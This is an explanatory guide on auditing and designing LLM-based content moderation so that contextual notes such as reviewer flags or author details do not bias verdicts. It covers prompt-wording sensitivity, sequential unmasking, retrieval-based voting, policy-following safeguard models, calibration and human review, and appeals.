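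Young and Matthews followed this approach in their audit of pain treatment. They could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale of pain severity. For decisions about strong painkillers, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in their first study, so they reported only that they had detected no difference.

### Reporting results across prompts

An effect found with one policy prompt may disappear when the wording changes. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave models five versions of the same grading instructions. When rerun with identical instructions, the models gave the same grade 89.8% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.89. Across the five wordings, agreement averaged 0.40 in the paper's main results, compared with 0.80 for people given the same wordings. These were grading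 tasks, so the drop may be a different size in moderation.

Testers should use several equivalent policy prompts and list "remove" first in half the runs and "allow" first in the other half. When they compare two versions of a post, they should keep the wording and order the same. With seven versions of each post, five wordings and two answer orders, a full audit of 1,000 posts takes 70,000 model calls. Randomly assigning each post one combination of wording and order cuts this to 7,000, but leaves only about 200 posts for each wording.

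Mizrahi and colleagues argued in 2024 for evaluating models on many prompts. A useful way to report the results is to list each effect under every wording, as *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) does for five wordings. For one model that checked solutions to problems, adding details of an earlier repair lowered the false alarm rate under all five, by between 0.43 and 1.74 percentage points.

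An average alone would hide how much the shift varies between policy prompts. Suppose the author line shifts verdicts by 4.0, 3.1, 5.2, 0.4 and 4.6 points under five prompts. The average is about 3.5, but the prompt with a shift of 0.4 may be a better choice for the platform. The tester would need to confirm this on new posts, since the lowest of five results may be low partly by luck.

A comparison of several models needs to measure both how consistent the models' ranking is across different wordings and how much each model's score changes. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the originality of models' writing, reports both. Both matter in moderation because a change in wording could make every model remove twice as many posts without changing which one is strictest.

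### What an audit can miss

An audit measures the effects of only those notes that someone thought to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues partly automated the choice of what to vary by giving a language model 30 sample applications and asking it to suggest details that might affect decisions. They tested each detail on 766 to 2,500 applications and found effects that earlier manual studies hadn't covered, including those of writing formality and fluency in Spanish. But the method still tests only the details that the model suggests. Notes can also interact, and ten optional notes make 1,024 combinations.

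Changing a written label, such as "The author is Jamaican", doesn't test how a model responds to subtler signs of the author's background. A model may ignore the label and still treat Jamaican dialect differently. Changing the label also leaves the post unchanged, although a person from another group might have written it differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore describe this kind of swap as a test of whether the model responds to the words, not as a full test of counterfactual fairness.

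Errors in the reviewers' labels can make a harmful note look almost harmless. Suppose the author line really caused 60 negative flips and 20 positive ones, but the reviewers mislabelled 30% of those posts. The audit would show 48 negative and 32 positive flips, as in the invented example, which is 16 extra errors instead of 40. Such a high error rate is plausible because verdicts flip most often on borderline posts, which people also find hard to label.

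Mistakes that the reviewers and the model share are harder to detect. If both misread a dialect as hostile, the audit will count wrongful removals as correct. Adding more posts to the audit won't fix this, but using reviewers who know the dialect might.

The results also apply only to the system the tester used. Young and Matthews gave 24 model configurations the same reference patient, and the share of responses choosing a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Zhang and Yang found that after an update to one small Mistral model, 93% of its scores for a set of research proposals were the same number. A model that gives nearly every post the same verdict could pass every invariance test, so the audit should always include both clear violations and clearly acceptable posts.

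## Designing a moderation process that limits biased notes

When an audit shows that a note has too much influence, the platform has to change how it reaches verdicts. The main options differ in how they work and in their drawbacks.

| Change | How it limits a biased note | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold irrelevant notes | The note never reaches the model | Staff must decide what is relevant to each rule, and their mistakes hide useful facts |
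| Judge the content first, then reveal the note | The software has a verdict on record before the note arrives | At least two model calls per post |
| Vote by similar past cases | The labels of past cases determine the verdict | A large and accurate library of decided cases |
| Use a model trained to apply supplied policies | Training rewards verdicts that follow the written rule | More computation than a small classifier needs |
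| Send uncertain verdicts to people | A person can correct the model | Reviewers' time |

### Withholding irrelevant notes

Leaving a note out of the prompt prevents it from biasing the verdict. In the compliance experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 corrected nearly twice as many of the older classifier's errors when it couldn't see that classifier's labels. Warnings, step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore retrieved text were less dependable.

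The platform needs a separate list of permitted notes for each rule, with everything else on file kept out of the prompt. For a rule against ethnic hatred, the list might include the thread's topic, the comment being answered and a glossary entry for any slang. For a rule against harassment, it might add the author's earlier messages to the same person.

In some forensic laboratories, a case manager reads the whole file and gives the examiner only what the examination requires. A platform could assign the case manager's job to a second model when its notes are free text that a fixed list can't sort. But the second model could introduce its own bias through what it selects, so the platform would have to audit it too.

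The main risk of withholding notes is losing evidence. If the list of notes allowed for hate speech decisions omits the thread's topic, the model has to judge "You people never learn" without the information that would settle its meaning. Withholding notes also doesn't remove clues in the post itself, such as dialect, that can bias the verdict.

### Judging the content first

Forensic scientists have a procedure for handling information that is useful but could bias an examiner. In 2008, Krane and colleagues proposed *sequential unmasking* for DNA analysis. The analyst first interprets the crime scene sample, recording which genetic markers it contains and how many people may have contributed to it, and sees the suspect's profile only afterwards. Mixed or degraded samples leave room for judgement, so an analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may read an ambiguous trace as a match.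 In 2015, Dror and colleagues extended the idea to other comparisons, such as fingerprints. In their version, examiners may revise their first conclusion but must document the change.

The best-known evidence is about the problem more than the remedy. In 2011 Dror and Hampikian gave 17 DNA analysts a mixed sample from a real criminal case without telling them the background of the case. The original analysts knew that another defendant had accused the suspect, and they had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the sample inconclusive. The original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways, and the study tested only leaving information out, not revealing it later.

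A moderation service could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. The model receives the rule, the post and any information it needs to understand the post, such as a slang definition.
2. It estimates the chance of a violation, and the software saves the estimate.
3. The software reveals the note in a second call and saves the new estimate.
4. If the verdict has changed, a person reviews the case, or a rule set in advance determines which verdict stands.

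Suppose the first estimate is 45%, and the note is a reviewer's flag with a likelihood ratio of 4. A fair second estimate is 77%. If the model moves to 97% instead, it has given the flag about 2.7 times its proper weight. Someone reading a log with only the final estimate would see a confident removal and couldn't tell that the model had overweighted the flag.

Models suit this procedure better than people in one respect, because a model begins each new conversation with only the text that the software supplies, while an examiner who has learned of a confession can't forget it. The platform can therefore get an independent first verdict at any time, even on a post that another reviewer has already decided.

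The second step is harder to design. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model may cling to an answer shown as its own or give too much weight to opposing advice. The platform could avoid both problems with an earlier verdict by not showing it to the model. Instead, software would use Bayes' rule to update the model's first estimate based on the reviewer's verdict and record on similar posts. That requires accurate probabilities and a reviewer whose errors are mostly independent of the model's.

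Sequential unmasking is still unproven for moderator models. The closest experiments, by Kumaran and colleagues on geography questions and Tapwal and colleagues on summaries, did not reveal a note after recording a moderation verdict.

### Deciding by similar past cases

A more radical change is to stop asking a language model for the verdict. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that decides by counting the labels of similar past posts.

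A model called NoteCap first turns each post into a structured summary. It copies out six to eight suspicious passages and adds the main claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software finds the 16 closest matches in a library of 40,000 decided cases. Each match that is similar enough to the new post counts as one vote for its own label. The required similarity varies by case and is higher for cases whose risk is only implied. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no match is close enough.

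Staff apply a new policy by changing the labels in the library, without changing the models. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added exemptions, such as for regret over a lost relationship or factual discussion of one individual, that changed the correct label for 10,000 posts. The table shows the share of test posts that each method labelled correctly, averaged over the four levels.

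| Method | Original policy | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B with the policy in its prompt | 50% | 46% |
| The same model with examples from a library that never changes | 65% | 54% |
| The same model after further training | 77% | 66% |
| Class-RAG, a trained model that also receives retrieved examples | 79% | 66% |
| CaseLaw | 84% | 83% |

CaseLaw's lead after the policy change is less impressive than it looks because its library received the new labels. About 8,000 cases would have changed if the exemptions affected all parts of the data equally. The system avoids retraining but requires the relabelling that written policies were supposed to avoid. A stronger prompted model might also have done better than Qwen, and the main experiment covers only one subject.

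CaseLaw's vote doesn't use the author's biography or an earlier verdict on the post, so neither can sway the result. It also can't use a true note that would explain a joke. Past decisions matter even more than they do for a prompted model, because CaseLaw counts every eligible label, including wrong ones, while a prompted model can disregard a precedent that seems wrong.

Building the library therefore takes the most effort. The average F1 was 84% with the full 40,000 cases. It fell to 64% with 1,000 cases, to 69% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 70% when three-quarters of the cases had near-copies in the library. Near-copies can repeat one labelling mistake many times in the same vote.

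Twenty senior moderators labelled the initial cases, and a random tenth received a second, blind review. Later batches come from the live system's logs and can enter the library if reviewers agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample. A batch that barely passes could have a disputed label on one case in twenty. At that rate, a library of 40,000 cases would have 2,000 disputed labels. Reviewers should decide each case before they see the logged label, because seeing it first could anchor them. Re-deciding stored cases from their facts could also help find wrong labels.

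When NoteCap wrote the summaries, the five closest cases were the same in all five runs on every validation post. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote them, the five cases changed for about 12% of safe posts and 8% of unsafe ones. So CaseLaw is very consistent on identical input, but this test doesn't show whether it gives the same verdict when a user rewords a post.

### Models trained to apply a supplied policy

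Another option is a language model trained to follow whatever policy the prompt contains. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, which anyone can download. They receive a policy and some content, reason in writing and then classify the content. The approach comes from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner, which was trained with rewards for matching expert judgements on policy-labelling tasks.

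OpenAI's results show a clear but limited gain. In the company's internal test, a model applied several policies to each text, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on every policy.

| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
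| gpt-oss-120b, without the special training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

These figures come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The scores in the first column look low partly because the standard is strict. If a model was right 86% of the time on each of five policies and its errors were independent, it would be right on all five for only 47% of texts.

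A model that applies the policy better may still use notes unfairly, and OpenAI's tests didn't vary notes. *LongGuard* offers some encouraging evidence, since it found that harmless surrounding text barely affected the 20-billion-parameter model. But Alloula and colleagues found no consistent link between how readily models follow a changed rule and how they respond to notes, so a platform would still have to test both.

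The model's written reasoning can help a reviewer, but OpenAI warns that it may include policy language that isn't in the supplied policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) addresses this by having a second model check each policy's reasoning for outside criteria, assumptions and the model's own default standards. That should catch reasoning that openly relies on a forbidden consideration, but it can't catch a note's influence on the verdict if the reasoning shows no sign of it.

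The main drawback is the computing power required. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. To limit this, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs closer review. It also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a platform with a stable rule and plenty of labels may prefer to train a classifier.

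A platform should also check that a specialised model is applying the platform's own policy. Llama Guard 4 judges content by its built-in policy unless the software replaces it, as Majumdar and colleagues had to do for their Bluesky test. A mismatch can let harmful content through. In Safety-Flag, Hu found that ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of harmful items across six datasets.

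### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

Platforms can't afford to have people check everything, so they often send human reviewers the cases in which the model is least confident. This works well only if low confidence is a good sign of error.

Safety-Flag tests two aspects of confidence on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. One is *calibration*, or whether a model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. All six general models that Hu tested were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from about 13 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B to 37 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy on harmful items but was 73 points off on harmless ones, many of which it confidently flagged.

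A simple correction called *temperature scaling* reduces this gap. Despite its name, it doesn't change how randomly the model chooses words. It rescales the probabilities after the model has answered:

adjusted log-odds = original log-odds / T

The tester fits T to labelled examples. The fitted values ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, so a stated confidence of 99% becomes about 85% for OLMo and 62% for Llama. The correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It doesn't change any verdict or the ranking of posts by confidence, so it can't help moderators choose which posts to review first.

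That choice depends on the second aspect, whether a model is less confident on the items it gets wrong. Hu measured each model's error rate on the half of the items it was most confident about, as if people had reviewed the other half. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half | Share of all errors in the half sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
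| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32% | 24.7% | 62% |

A random half of the posts would include 50% of the errors, so OLMo's confidence helps only modestly. Even for Qwen, people would have to review half of all posts, including the hardest cases, and they also make mistakes on those. A platform that can review only 2% of posts should expect to catch a much smaller share of its errors.

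Safety-Flag didn't test notes, and a model's confidence probably wouldn't reveal their influence. Suppose a platform sends a post to a person whenever the model is less than 80% confident in its verdict. The model gives a post a 45% chance of violation, so it is only 55% confident in allowing it, and a person would review the post. If a false note raises the estimate to 95%, the model wrongly removes the post with 95% confidence, and nobody reviews the decision.

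To detect a biased note, the platform can run the model with and without it and send the case to a human reviewer if the verdict flips or the probability changes by more than the note warrants. Temperature scaling can't replace this check, because it adjusts every 95% probability the same way, whether the post or the note produced it. Reviewers should also see a random sample of confident verdicts, which could expose errors that both runs share. The extra model calls may be affordable if only some posts come with notes.

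### Writing rules for models

Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, give some of the most detailed practical advice on policy prompts. They had led trust and safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook, and they drew on their own experiments with models of the GPT-4 period. They recommend:

- using headings, lists and bold type for defined terms
- putting the most common category first, which usually means describing allowed content before forbidden content
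- telling the model to work through the categories in order
- defining basic terms, such as "protected characteristic", before using them in rules
- splitting broad rules into narrower ones, so that staff can see where the model gets confused
- listing what each category excludes as well as what it includes, with the exclusions first

They published no measurements, and the advice about order may not suit newer models. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, moving exceptions to the front changed verdicts, which is a reason to test any such edit before using it.

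Long policies are also hard for people to check. In Willner and Chakrabarti's sample rule on hate crimes, the list of included content ends with an exclusion. Someone other than the author should read every policy prompt for slips like this.

Sources disagree about how long a moderation policy should be. According to an online tutorial, *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, early testing favours policies of 400–600 tokens, or very roughly 300–450 English words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. But detail can help. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts a full moderation policy. Models did better with these drafts than with bare definitions or labelled examples, and in several subjects the drafts were competitive with expert-written sections. A sensible compromise is to give the model only the rules that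 could apply to the post, but to state those rules fully.

The tutorial also recommends avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually" and providing a way to send ambiguous cases to a person. Teams that lack expertise in a subject can start from a published policy. For example, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces prompts on six risks, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. OpenAI describes them as a starting point that developers should adapt.

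None of this advice covers notes, so a policy prompt needs separate instructions for them. In the football example, these could be "Use the thread's topic only to work out whom the comment addresses. An earlier reviewer's decision may be wrong." If the platform has measured the reviewer's accuracy on similar posts, the prompt should include that too.

The prompt should keep the platform's rules separate from what users write, because text written by the person being judged should have no authority over the verdict. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that apply supplied policies, gives gpt-oss-safeguard the policy in the developer message and the conversation in the user message.

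### Recording every prompt change

A small edit to a prompt can change thousands of verdicts, so a platform needs to know exactly what the model received each time. Saving the template isn't enough, because the software adds different notes to each post. For every verdict, the record should include:

- the complete text of the prompt, including retrieved passages
- the version of the policy prompt and the exact version of the model
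- the model's settings, such as its temperature and level of reasoning
- the source and date of each note
- the verdict, the probability if available and the stated reason
- any later change by a reviewer or on appeal

A separate log should record who changed the policy prompt, why, and how many verdicts flipped on a fixed set of test posts. If successful appeals double in one week, staff can then check whether a prompt edit, a model update or a new kind of note came just before the increase. They can also find and recheck every post moderated with the faulty version.

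These records may include private facts about users and the people who reported them, so the platform should restrict access and delete the records when the time for appeals and audits has passed.

### Notice, appeal and outside audit

Users and outside experts can catch biased notes that a platform's staff overlook, but only if they know the notes exist. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) make eight recommendations on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. These include that companies disclose when and how they use automation in content decisions, that users be able to appeal and provide context, and that human moderators decide those appeals promptly. In its March announcement, Meta promised a human decision only for appeals over disabled accounts.

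The recommendations don't mention notes, but each clearly applies to them. A useful notice would name the rule, state whether a model made the decision, and list the information considered besides the post. For example, it might read, "An automated system removed your comment under the rule against hostile generalisations. It considered the comment and the topic of the thread, which it recorded as 'new mosque'." A user who had posted in a football thread could immediately point out the mistake. If the notice gave only the rule, the user would probably argue about the meaning of "you people" and never learn that the system had recorded the wrong topic.

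The notice to the user can't always disclose a note in full. A note may come from someone who reported a threat, and quoting it could identify that person. Details of how the system detects coordinated abuse could help people evade detection. In such cases, the notice could state only the kind of note, and the appeal reviewer could read its content. The reviewer should judge the post and the user's explanation before seeing the disputed note and the original verdict.

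EFF also asks companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, particularly in languages with little training data, among marginalised groups and in conflict zones. It wants the same scrutiny for outside vendors, which matters because a vendor may add notes that the platform never sees. To check a company's own audit, an outsider would need:

- a list of every kind of note, its source and the rules it may affect
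- the policy prompts, including earlier versions
- flip rates for each kind of note, beside those for placebo notes and identical reruns
- error rates by language and region
- a way to run new posts and notes through the live system

The last item matters most, because a company could otherwise choose test posts on which its system does well. The Oversight Board has called for independent oversight of Meta's move to LLMs and for enough data to assess their performance. But the Board's access to Meta's system is confidential, so outsiders may not be able to check all of its conclusions.

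People disagree about whether the law should require any of these measures. EFF opposes laws that force platforms to automate moderation, or that dictate their technical choices in order to favour or disfavour particular expression. A law requiring platforms to disclose which notes a model received would fit that position better than one prescribing what the prompt must contain.
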